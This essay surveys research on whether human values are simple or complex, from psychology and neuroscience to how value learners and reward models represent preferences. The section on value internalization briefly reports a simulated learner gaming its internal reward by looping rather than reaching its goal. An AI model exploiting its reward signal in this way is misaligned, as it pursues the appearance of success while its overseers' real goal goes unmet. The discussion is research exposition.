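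Haidt thinks that people settle such conflicts by looking at the question from each side in turn until one side feels right. Sotala suggests that a value learner could predict where this process would end for a particular person. But he notes that the result may depend on the order in which the person considers different dilemmas, because intuitions that are overruled in one may weaken and count for less in the next. If so, even a complete matrix for Mara today wouldn't be enough to predict what she would value after reflection without also knowing how she reflects, and on what.

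Sotala admits that his account has little room for unemotional reasoning. In *dual-process* models, people make moral judgements partly through quick feelings and partly through slower calculation. Psychologists used these models to predict, correctly, that less emotional people would more often approve of harming one person to save several. The matrix does not predict this, because it produces judgements only by adding up feelings. Sotala also mentions that the matrix can represent an addict's wish to stop as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but doesn't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway.

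Sotala focused on liking rather than wanting because it seems less worthwhile for a machine to help people get things they want but don't like, as in a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Focusing on liking makes his definition less useful for predicting what people do, but possibly more useful for deciding what to do for them.

The most serious weakness is that the theory makes no new predictions yet. Sotala says it is not specific enough and that later work would address this. Any concept can be a value, with any entry, so a theorist can always find a matrix to fit what somebody has already done. Hedonism and the drive theory had the same problem with soldiers and hunger strikers. A fair test would be to measure someone's entries, give her an experience that changes one of them, and predict which other choices will change and by how much. By 2019, according to Creighton,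 Sotala was working on a different approach, which treats a person as a system of several agents.

### Why the learner needs similar concepts

A machine can use such a matrix only if it can tell what the rows refer to. John Maxwell, another of the researchers in the 2019 overview, argued that a safe AI needs an *ontology*, or set of concepts for describing the world, that can express human values. Turchin and Denkenberger quote his argument that if an AI generates its own ontology, the concepts will almost certainly either capture our values too crudely or be so numerous that finding our values among them is "its own project".

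Suppose a learner has only one concept, "drug", for penicillin, coffee and heroin. Any number it gives that concept will be badly wrong about at least one of them, and more evidence about Mara won't help. Now suppose it has ten million concepts, one for every combination of substance, dose and setting. These include the right distinctions, but the learner will have no evidence about most of the concepts and will have to guess which ones belong together.

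People's own concepts also change, and their values change with them. As *What's a good ontology?* points out, nobody can prioritize civil rights without the concept of them, and nobody wanted to explore other planets before learning that they existed. Constantin proposes that an agent should judge a change to its concepts by the values it holds before the change. Someone with ordinary sympathies would refuse a pill that turned her into a sociopath, even though she would be glad of it afterwards. This rule prevents some disasters, but it makes the outcome depend on the concepts and values the agent starts with.

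In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner does better when it groups things as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, and another 200 to rate the actions for morality, honesty, enjoyability and seven other qualities. They also obtained a table of similarities from each of 20 language models. A simple learner then used one of these tables, which it could not change, to learn the ratings by trial and error.

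The table matters because it determines how the learner generalises. Suppose that the learner knows the scores of two actions, y₀ and y₁, measured from a neutral 0, and that a new action is equally similar to both. In a simplified case that Wynn and colleagues work out, its estimate for the new action is

ŷ = c(y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + d),

where c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, d is the similarity between the two known actions, and σ² is a constant. Say that stealing sweets scores −40 and refusing to pay a taxi driver scores −30, with σ² at 1 and d at 0.5. If the learner sees that leaving a restaurant without paying is similar to both, with c at 0.6, it estimates −28 and avoids it. If its table has c at only 0.1, it estimates about −5 and may well try it.

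The learner practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. It made more moral choices among these new actions when a model's table was more like the human one, with a correlation of 0.63. To check whether this was only because better language models are better at everything, the researchers gradually moved each model's table towards the human one, and the learner's performance improved for every model. When they instead counted two actions as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of letters, the learner averaged 52 out of 100 for morality on the new actions, compared with 71 when it used human similarities.

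Human-like similarities helped less with some ratings than with others. The correlation was 0.61 for integrity and 0.55 for social status, but only 0.23 for enjoyability, and there was no reliable benefit for difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. The same could be true of enjoyment. If so, shared concepts help a learner most with values that people largely share, and less with the entries where Mara's matrix differs from her neighbour's. The experiment could not test this directly, because the researchers averaged everyone's ratings, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

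The simple learners of 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. In a later revision, Wynn and colleagues gave the same task to nine language models trained as chatbots, including GPT-4o. Most chose fewer than one immoral action on average, so the task could hardly distinguish between them, and the correlation with human-like similarity fell to 0.1. Other researchers have begun to change a model's concepts deliberately. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained vision models to group pictures more as people do, and found that the models also handled unfamiliar images better.

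Maxwell's fear that an AI's concepts would be too crude therefore looks less serious now, at least for ordinary situations that people have often written about. The other half of his dilemma remains, because someone still has to pick out people's values from everything else a large language model represents.

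## How a few basic rewards could give rise to many learned values

Mara was born without a concept of a hospital, so she must have acquired the −7 for safety beside "hospital" in her matrix later. But she was probably born able to feel pain and to dislike being alone. The drive theorist and the matrix theorist may therefore both be right about different stages of one process. The short lists of drives would describe the rule a person starts with, and the large matrix would describe what that rule has produced by the time she is thirty.

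Similarly, two copies of a short computer program will print different tables if they read different files as they run. Everything that happens to a person plays the same role as the file.

A basic reward could lead to a learned value in two ways. Mara might work out what something is worth to her from her beliefs about what it leads to. Its value to her should then change as soon as those beliefs change or the reward at the end loses its appeal. Or she might first want something as a means and later come to want it for itself, in which case she could keep wanting it after either change.

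### Values derived from beliefs

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values are not irreducibly complex. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things that nearly everyone values, such as health, and from the harm scorpions can do.

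He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value that o has in itself and the xᵢ are other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. The impact of o on one of these is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)].

Here ¬x means that x doesn't happen, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. The first bracket is what she expects if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't.

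His example is a woman called Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want the flu. The numbers here are invented because he gives none. Having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 10 percent without the vaccine and 4 percent with it. The vaccination's impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If the sore arm is worth −1 in itself, the vaccination is worth 5 overall.

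| What is true of Miriam | Value of flu | Risk she expects without vaccine | Risk she expects with vaccine | Value of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has ordinary beliefs | −100 | 10% | 4% | 5 |
| She thinks she is already nearly immune | −100 | 1% | 1% | −1 |
| She thinks the vaccine causes flu | −100 | 10% | 20% | −11 |
| She is frail | −500 | 10% | 4% | 29 |

How much Miriam dislikes the flu and how much she dislikes a sore arm stay the same across the first three rows, and only her beliefs change. Someone who recorded her attitude to vaccination as a separate value would write down three different numbers, but a learner that knew her beliefs could derive all three from those two dislikes.

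The formula needs a small correction for longer chains, because it counts the same difference twice at each added link. Suppose Miriam doesn't mind the flu itself, but it would cut her chance of getting to her sister's wedding from 90 percent to 40 percent, and the wedding is worth 100 to her. The formula compares "flu" and "no flu" with each other, so it gives "no flu" a value of 50 and "flu" a value of −50. The gap between them is 100, so a vaccine that cuts her risk of flu by 6 percentage points seems to be worth 6. But the vaccine only raises her chance of reaching the wedding from 85 to 88 percent, which is worth 3. Multiplying the change in x's probability by V(x) alone fixes this, as long as the sum includes only the immediate effects of each outcome.

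With that repair, the formula can regenerate many values from a few, including values nobody has ever expressed. De Font-Reaulx thinks this matters most for unprecedented events. Spotify can predict which songs someone will like from what similar people have played, but nobody has past reactions to a new kind of catastrophe. People can still predict that others would hate it, because it would destroy things they care about.

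Values could still be complex, because the formula lets r(o) differ from zero for any number of outcomes, just as a utility function can be a lookup table. De Font-Reaulx's examples of things people value include burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring a goal. Wanting a burger is easy to trace back to hunger, but a Liverpool supporter asked why he wants Liverpool to score will soon have no reason to give beyond caring about Liverpool. The scorpion is an easy case because it threatens something that almost everyone values, but nobody could use the same reasoning to work out which football team Macron's cousin supports.

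The derivation also requires the person's beliefs, including the false ones, and these may take longer to describe than her values. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes it is almost harmless, but leaves the question open.

### Values that outlive their source

The Liverpool supporter may have started going to matches to be with his father. In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often become independent of whatever first produced them, which he called *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a man who went to sea to earn a living and still longed for the sea after he had become a rich banker.

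Like the banker's longing, human values as Sotala defines them keep their appeal even if they lose their link to the reward that first produced them.

Psychologists can cut such a link deliberately with an *outcome-devaluation* experiment. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. When they returned the lever, it delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. The rats that had become ill after eating the earned pellets pressed less than the others, which suggests that they had been pressing because they expected those pellets and wanted them.

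Adams then varied the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness pressed less afterwards, as in the earlier experiment. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food.

This shows that behaviour can outlast the reward that taught it, but the behaviour may be only a habit. The rat may press the lever without wanting what it delivers, much as someone might drive towards her old office on a Saturday without wanting to go there. A better test of whether an animal values something is whether it will learn a new behaviour to get it. In 2005, John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted food, put them off the food, and then gave them a new lever that produced only the cue. The rats still learned to press it, so the cue could reward them even after the food had lost its value. This is much closer to what Allport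 had in mind.

The salt-starved rats described earlier, however, changed their attitude to a lever at once, before they had tasted the salt again. So whether rats recalculate a value or keep an old one seems to depend on the kind of cue or action and how much practice they have had.

The results for people are mixed. In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty had people press buttons for chocolates or corn chips, then had them eat one of these until they wanted no more. People who had practised for one day pressed less for the food they were sick of, but those who had practised for three days didn't. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through long practice, using variants of four published designs. Four laboratories tried again together and in 2022 also reported no overall effect of longer practice, though an exploratory analysis suggested an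 effect in people under less stress. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 when they gave people only a fraction of a second to respond, so perhaps people form habits easily but can usually override them.

A three-day experiment with button presses tells us little about a thirty-year attachment to football. It is also hard to rule out that a new reward now sustains an old value. The banker may long for the sea because he now enjoys the wind, or because his best memories are of ships, and an experimenter would have to remove all such rewards to show that the longing needs none of them. There is good evidence that rats can go on valuing a cue after the source of its value has gone. The evidence for humans is mostly everyday observation, though there is a lot of it.

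### Learning to supply the reward oneself

Parents who praise a child for sharing hope that she will still share when they have left the room. An ordinary reinforcement learner would stop once the praise stopped. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) showed this with a simulated learner on a grid of 25 squares. The learner received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the learner soon stopped going to the square, which was reasonable because steps still carried a penalty and reaching the square no longer brought a reward.

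A second learner had also been training a network to predict the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward at each step was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here just the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. This learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

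The learner could also teach itself. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it with a caregiver on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and gave it grids with five. Guided only by its own predictions, it did better than a copy that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still had the caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached the square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way first. The learner kept helping the second player after the caregiver was gone.

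The method has two weaknesses that human upbringing may share. First, when the network had seen only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner found ways to collect more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. In one case it went round in loops. Second, a caregiver might praise the learner for moving the boulder, since that is the helpful part. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a simple learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal. A child whose parents praise her for good marks when they want her to be curious may make a similar mistake.

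The taught value lasts in the simulation because the programmers stop training the network when the caregiver leaves, so the network never learns that the rewards have ended. As far as anyone knows, learning in a child's brain can't be switched off like this, so the simulation doesn't explain why taught values last in people. The program is very simple by the standards of 2026, but its design resembles the reward models that companies use to train chatbots, which are networks that learn to stand in for human judges.

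### What a genome can hold

If most values come from a compact inborn rule, the rule has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes. That information has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. By a common estimate, an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold, so nobody inherits the detailed wiring of an adult brain.

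Size alone doesn't rule out inheriting a detailed table of adult values, though people often conclude that nobody could. At one byte per entry, the invented matrix of 10,000 concepts and seven rewards would take up 70 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of one percent of the genome. Even the version with an entry for every pair of concepts would fit, though it would fill nearly half the genome.

The rows are a bigger obstacle than the numbers. Hospitals and aeroplanes are far too recent for natural selection to have produced an inborn attitude to them. Death is ancient enough, but Alex Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, describes a different problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). To make people afraid of death directly, the genome would have to build a circuit that becomes active when someone thinks about death. But children learn the concept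 of death, and the neurons that come to represent it are probably not in the same place in every brain, so the genome has nowhere to attach the circuit.

Turner compares this to building an AI that values trees. Its programmers may be sure that it will learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write a program that will find the concept among the network's numbers. The wiring of the senses, however, is fixed in advance, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to the nerve cells of the eye and have it trigger a reward. In Turner's view, genes can't build a detector for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone else's higher status.

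One objection is that concepts might form in predictable places. The brain areas that detect edges are in roughly the same position in most people, so perhaps the concept of a person reliably forms at a certain distance from them. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different brain maps. A circuit wired to the concept's usual location would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. He first put the chance that the genome can detect thoughts about other people at under 4 percent. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8 percent chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3 percent.

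Turner's critics think he underrates what simple cues can do. A newly hatched chick follows the first large thing that moves near it, which is nearly always its mother. The inborn detector is so crude that a human or a glider can trigger it, but by the time it switches off, the chick has learned to recognise its mother in detail. The critics suggest that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy begin the same way, with a rough inborn cue that picks out the right concept while the concept is still forming. Turner replies that imprinting works on things the chick can see, so it doesn't show that genes can pick out an abstract idea. He says he gets stuck whenever he tries to think of a specific cue for something like "this person is cheating me".

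Another objection is that the body already had control systems for hunger, fear and mating long before the cortex evolved. These systems change heart rate and hormone levels, and the brain senses the changes. Because the cortex learns to predict these sensations, the thought of a stranger with a knife comes to trigger the old fear system, without the genome having to specify where that thought is in the brain. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence shows that the mechanism extends to abstract concepts.

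Attitudes and biases are partly heritable, as some people point out, but they needn't be encoded in the genome. Skill at mathematics is also partly heritable, though genes don't encode algebra. Genes can affect how fast someone learns or how strongly she reacts to reward, and these differences alone will make some values more likely.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as "directly". Both sides accept that inborn machinery uses fairly simple signals to influence which concepts people come to value. If the critics are right, the inborn list includes separate mechanisms for jealousy, kinship and fairness, which makes it longer than Panksepp's seven systems but still much shorter than an adult's matrix.

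### A steering system and a learning system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, assigns the rule and its results to different parts of the brain in *Two Subsystems* (2026), part of an online series about brain-like AI. What he calls the *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless at first but gradually become useful with experience. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. Genes specify it in detail, and one of its most important jobs is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a person may have fairly similar learning subsystems, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

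The division explains why the brain processes vision twice. A dark shape growing larger above a mouse is probably a bird of prey, and an inborn circuit makes the mouse run. This circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and genes can't specify which of its neurons will represent a growing dark shape. So the mouse has a second, cruder visual system at a fixed location in its brainstem.

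Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. The steering subsystem contains nothing that represents debt, popularity or soy sauce, so goals involving them must come from inborn rewards and learned concepts. He doesn't expect inborn circuits to match English words one to one. An "altruism drive" would be some circuit that is part of why people enjoy helping others, and its workings might look nothing like the dictionary definition of altruism.

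Byrnes thinks that both of his subsystems have existed for at least half a billion years and have evolved together. His account sounds like the old theory of the *triune brain*, in which a mammal's brain has a reptile's brain inside it, but he agrees with biologists that this theory is wrong. They rejected it partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers.

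It is harder to explain how the steering subsystem gets information about things it can't represent. It can detect sugar on the tongue, but people also feel good when they learn that a friend in another country has recovered from an illness. Byrnes says that each such case needs a specific explanation of how the information reaches the steering subsystem, and that social instincts are the difficult case. The anatomy is also unsettled. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, while Panksepp placed parts of his inborn circuits for fear and rage in the amygdala. But the rats that still played after losing their neocortex fit Byrnes's account well.

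The inborn part may also not be small. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Byrnes's division favorably, but also describes an earlier proposal that evolution built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. An inborn rule with several hundred signals would still be a long list, though far shorter than a person's matrix.

### Why evolution might reward play

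Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but an animal can't observe how many descendants it will have, so it has to learn from something else. Satinder Singh and colleagues (2009), whose work Sotala summarises, asked which rewards would serve it best. They define the optimal reward function as

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the whole life history of an animal that learns from reward r, F(h) is its fitness, and E averages over the environments it might be born into. In words, the best reward is whichever one leads a learner to the fittest life on average, even if the reward itself never mentions fitness.

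In one simulation, nothing the agents did in the first half of their lives could affect their fitness. In the second half, they could raise it, but only by doing several simpler actions in the right order. The best reward function gave the agents reward for the simple actions from the start. Agents with this reward function practised these actions in the first half of their lives, so they learned the useful sequences, once they became possible, sooner than agents that had not practised.

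This fills a gap in the drive theory, which couldn't explain why a well-fed animal with company would do anything. Play can be a basic reward even though it satisfies no present need, because in the past, animals that played benefited later. The result depends on the world Singh and colleagues designed, in which practice would be useful, and on the reward functions they chose to compare. It shows how selection could produce a love of play, but evidence that it did has to come from animals.

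### Where culture comes in

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks most of the values people talk about, such as fairness or loyalty, are concepts they learn from language rather than something built into the brainstem. In his account, as the brain learns to predict what people say and do, it builds a space of concepts in which those that occur together are close to each other. It then attaches reward to regions of this space, so a good feeling about one concept spreads to its neighbours. This would explain why someone's views on taxes predict her views on guns, although neither implies the other.

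According to Millidge, basic rewards dominate when people are hungry or in danger. When people are fed and safe, these rewards give little guidance, so people do what their culture has taught them to think they should. The success of word vectors in predicting average ratings of pleasantness fits his account, since the vectors are also learned from which words occur together. But it would fit any theory in which people's writing reflects what they like.

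Millidge calls his proposal speculative and expects many details to be wrong. Byrnes's experience suggests a serious objection. He got to know a couple of sociopaths very well, and writes that they understood the world, themselves and language. Yet sociopaths like these seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If learning concepts from language were enough to give people the usual values, they should have ended up with those values too. People also learn what to say about their values, which can differ from what motivates them. Millidge would answer that the values people profess are the ones we should want a machine to have. That may be so, but it is a claim about what to build, and it does not help predict what Mara will do this evening.

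Roger Dearnaley suggests that a value learner should take "human values" to mean the evolved intuitions and tastes that nearly all people share, from a sense of fairness to a liking for flowers and mild weather. Some of these could depend on circumstances. For instance, people who grow up in a society under threat might all come to care more about unity and less about individual freedom. The learner could then use evolutionary psychology to decide what to look for. Dearnaley also notes that one description of these values already fits in a genome.

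That description is short but unhelpful, like Yudkowsky's tiny program that replays the history of life. To read values off a genome, one would have to grow a person from it or simulate one in great detail. Critics also object that evolution gave people a taste for dominance and a readiness to side with their own group against others, which nobody should want a machine to adopt. Dearnaley replies that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their values and revise them, and that his definition does not cover matters on which people disagree. That leaves out most of politics and nearly everything that distinguishes Mara from her neighbour.

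### The same drives with a different history

Suppose Mara has an identical twin, Tess, who spent that bad winter at home. They have the same genes and, as far as anyone can tell, the same drives. But hospitals frighten Tess much less, so a visit to the friend is worth 10 to Tess and only 4 to Mara. If someone offers them each a cinema ticket worth 6 when dinner is over, Tess will go to the hospital and Mara to the film. A learner that had only a perfect description of their inborn rule would have to predict that they would do the same thing.

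Societies differ in this way too. Many people grow up to love chillies, which hurt anyone who isn't used to them. Sotala describes three ways Haidt thinks a culture may shape moral intuitions. Children may be born able to develop many intuitions and lose those that nobody around them encourages, much as they lose the ability to hear sounds their language doesn't use. Customs may teach a pattern that later ideas fit into. In the Indian state of Orissa, for example, foreigners and dogs may come near a temple's entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. Someone who has followed such rules all her life may find the idea of holiness obvious. Children may also absorb their friends' norms, perhaps most permanently between the ages of 9 and 15.

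So K(values | inborn rule) may still be large, even if K(values | inborn rule, history) is small. A learner needs either the history or its results, and the history would be much longer. A diary of only 100 words a day would run to more than a million words by the time Mara was thirty, and it would leave out most of what had shaped her. The matrix, which records the results, is shorter, and a learner can fill in some of it by asking her. But it doesn't show which entries Mara has derived from her beliefs and which she now holds for their own sake, so the learner couldn't tell which ones would change if she found out she was wrong about something.

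## How many dimensions measured preferences need

For decades, psychologists have asked people what matters to them, and companies that train chatbots have collected large numbers of people's choices between pairs of answers. In both kinds of data, a few dimensions account for much of the variation. Whether this means that values are simple depends on what a dimension is and how researchers decide how many there are.

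### Turning many answers into a few scores

Suppose 500 people rate how well four statements describe them. Two statements are about power ("I like being in charge" and "I want people to look up to me") and two are about care ("I go out of my way to help" and "I worry about strangers in trouble"). In this invented example, the answers have these correlations:

| | In charge | Looked up to | Helps | Worries |
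|---|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Looked up to | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Helps | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Worries | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from person to person, after rescaling each answer to have a variance of 1. If C is the table and w is the list of weights, whose squares must add up to 1, the best w satisfies

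Cw = λw,

where λ is the variance of the weighted sum and is as large as possible. Here the best weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the first component contrasts power with care. Its λ is 2, half the total variance of 4. The next component gives all four answers a weight of ½ and has a λ of 1.2, or 30 percent of the total. The last two have 10 percent each. A researcher could therefore replace the four answers with two scores and lose only a fifth of the variation.

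The second component measures how highly someone rates everything, and may only show that some people tend to choose high numbers. Values researchers often subtract each person's average rating before the analysis, which would remove this component. Power versus care would then account for 71 percent of the remaining variation, so a reasonable choice of method can change the answer from two main dimensions to one. The choice of questions matters as much. Adding two statements about music that correlate 0.6 with each other and 0 with the rest would add a component with a λ of 1.6 without any change in people's values.

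*Factor analysis* assumes that a few hidden factors produce the answers. Each answer xⱼ is a weighted sum of the factors fₖ, plus a remainder eⱼ that belongs to that question alone:

xⱼ = Σₖ lⱼₖfₖ + eⱼ.

A power factor and a care factor that correlate at −0.33, with weights of about 0.77, reproduce the table exactly. Two other factors, one for power against care and one for general enthusiasm, also reproduce it exactly. A researcher can't determine from the correlations which pair is real, so she usually chooses the one that is easier to interpret.

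### Ten values, sixteen desires and four kinds of goal

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a study of values in 20 countries. He asked people, mostly schoolteachers and university students, to rate 56 values, such as social power and a world at peace, as guiding principles in their lives. He then used *multidimensional scaling*, which places two values close together on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. The values formed a rough circle, which he divided into ten regions: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are usually compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

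In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle more finely, into 19 values instead of ten. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so where one value ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convenience. Within the same theory, one can also combine the ten values into four larger groups or describe the whole circle with two axes. Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch later tested the questionnaire for the 19 values on more than 53,000 people in 49 cultural groups.

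In 1998, Steven Reiss and Susan Havercamp reported a factor analysis of a questionnaire about what people want and enjoy. The questionnaire began with more than 300 statements, and about 2,500 people answered some version of it. Reiss and Havercamp found 15 basic desires, and Reiss later added a sixteenth, saving. His list includes eating, romance, physical activity and vengeance. None of these four is among Schwartz's ten values, probably because Schwartz asked about guiding principles, and few people would call eating a guiding principle.

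Other psychologists have started from a dictionary to avoid choosing the questions themselves. They assume that if a goal matters to many people, their language will have a word for it. Benjamin Wilkowski and colleagues (2020) collected about a thousand English nouns that name goals, and asked people how much they pursued each one. The answers fell into four groups: prominence, such as wealth and status; inclusiveness, or getting on with all kinds of people; preventing bad outcomes; and tradition. Earlier studies of words for values found six factors in Estonian and eight in Dutch.

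This method reduces the researcher's influence but doesn't eliminate it, since somebody still has to decide which nouns name goals. A language may also have twenty words for success and none for wanting to read alone, so factor analysis will detect the desire for success more easily.

These counts can all be right, just as Europe can be divided into four regions or more than forty countries. But none of them is a count of basic rewards. People who want power may also want achievement because the same upbringing taught them both or because one inborn drive produced both, and a factor analysis would look the same in either case.

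### What a short profile predicts

In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values, as reported by the people themselves and by their partners or acquaintances. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and benevolence, security, conformity and achievement only marginally. Social pressure may explain some of the weak relationships, because most people help their friends whether or not they consider helping a guiding principle.

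This makes it hard to predict Mara's evening from ten scores. Whether she visits the hospital depends partly on benevolence, one of the values that predict behaviour least well. Even if a value and a behaviour had a correlation of 0.3, the value would account for only 9 percent of the variation in that behaviour between people. A profile is more useful for predicting what someone will do on average over a year, because the effects of hunger, tiredness and the weather partly cancel out.

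A reader that already knows a lot about people can infer much more from a short profile. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven language models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, and added a short description of that value. The description of power, for example, mentions social status and control over people and resources. The models then answered a 40-item questionnaire about values and five others about personality, charity and everyday behaviour.

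Yehudai and colleagues combined the answers into simulated populations and compared them with people. The maps of the ten values were similar, with scores of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also checked whether the correlations between each value and each behaviour formed the same pattern as in human studies. Averaged over models, agreement was 0.78 for a charity game and 0.73 for everyday behaviour, but only 0.45 for choosing between charitable causes and 0.39 for a general tendency to help.

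So a value prompt of a couple of sentences can reproduce much of what psychologists know about how values correlate with each other and with behaviour. But a simulation could match all of these correlations across a population and still be wrong about most of a particular person's choices. A single dominant value also can't describe everybody. Yehudai and colleagues cite studies in which up to 53 percent of people had no dominant value, and their simulated populations resembled people most when the models representing this group received no value prompt.

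### Splitting a reward model into parts

People who help to train chatbots usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. If they are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if i scores one point more, it is 73 percent. A reward model of this kind gives every answer a single number, which assumes that everybody has the same taste.

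Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for several tastes in the same data. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, φ, then computes the score as w·φ, where w is a list of weights. If everyone shares the part of the network that produces φ, only w differs between people. In the smaller of their two main models, φ and w each had 2,048 numbers.

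For each of 550,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues subtracted the φ of the rejected answer from the φ of the chosen one, then ran a principal component analysis on the differences. People made some of these choices and GPT models made others, so the components don't describe purely human preferences.

The first component alone did about as well as an ordinary reward model. On a general test of reward models, it picked the right answer 73.5 percent of the time with the smaller model, compared with 73.3 percent for ordinary training. Later components were more specialised. One chose the more humorous answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the ordinary reward model. Luo and colleagues picked that component as the best of 100 on the same test, so the 96 percent figure is probably somewhat too high.

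They also adapted the weights of the first 100 components to five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, using only five examples of each. This raised average accuracy from 71 to 90 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to 93 percent for the larger. Using more than 100 components brought little further improvement. With the smaller model, 100 random directions reached 85 percent, almost three-quarters of the gain, so much of that model's improvement came from having many directions to combine rather than from finding the particular dimensions of human taste. With the larger model, the best random directions achieved only about a third of the gain.

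Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, started from differences between people. Their method learns a small set of shared reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and gives each person i her own mixture of them:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σ_b wᵢ_b R_b(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the person's weights wᵢ_b are never negative and add up to 1. The method needs many people's choices to learn the shared functions, but after that it only has to learn a few weights for each new person.

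| Data | People | Accuracy of one shared model | Accuracy of personal mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, with very different tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 150 examples per training user | 40 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 1,286 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The first row gives little evidence about human beings. The simulated people were themselves mixtures of ten existing reward models, which favored a method that looks for mixtures. PRISM is a better test, because its participants came from 75 countries and many of their conversations concerned values. The improvement on PRISM is large, considering that the method had only about four choices from each person. That is too few to learn much about anyone, so some of the gain may come from better shared functions rather than from the personal weights.

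Accuracies of 60 or 70 percent should be judged against how often people agree with each other. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people comparing answers for them agreed about 73 percent of the time. A model of everyone's preferences can't do much better than that on similar data. A model of one person's preferences could, because its limit is how often she would choose the same answer if asked again.

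### Explaining choices in words

A component with 2,048 weights is hard to interpret. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for differences people could name between answers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each item with a few features from a fixed list. The list had 32 features for each of seven datasets of choices, and a typical pair of answers differed in about four. A language model then described each feature in plain English, such as "uses emojis", and another checked whether the description fitted new examples.

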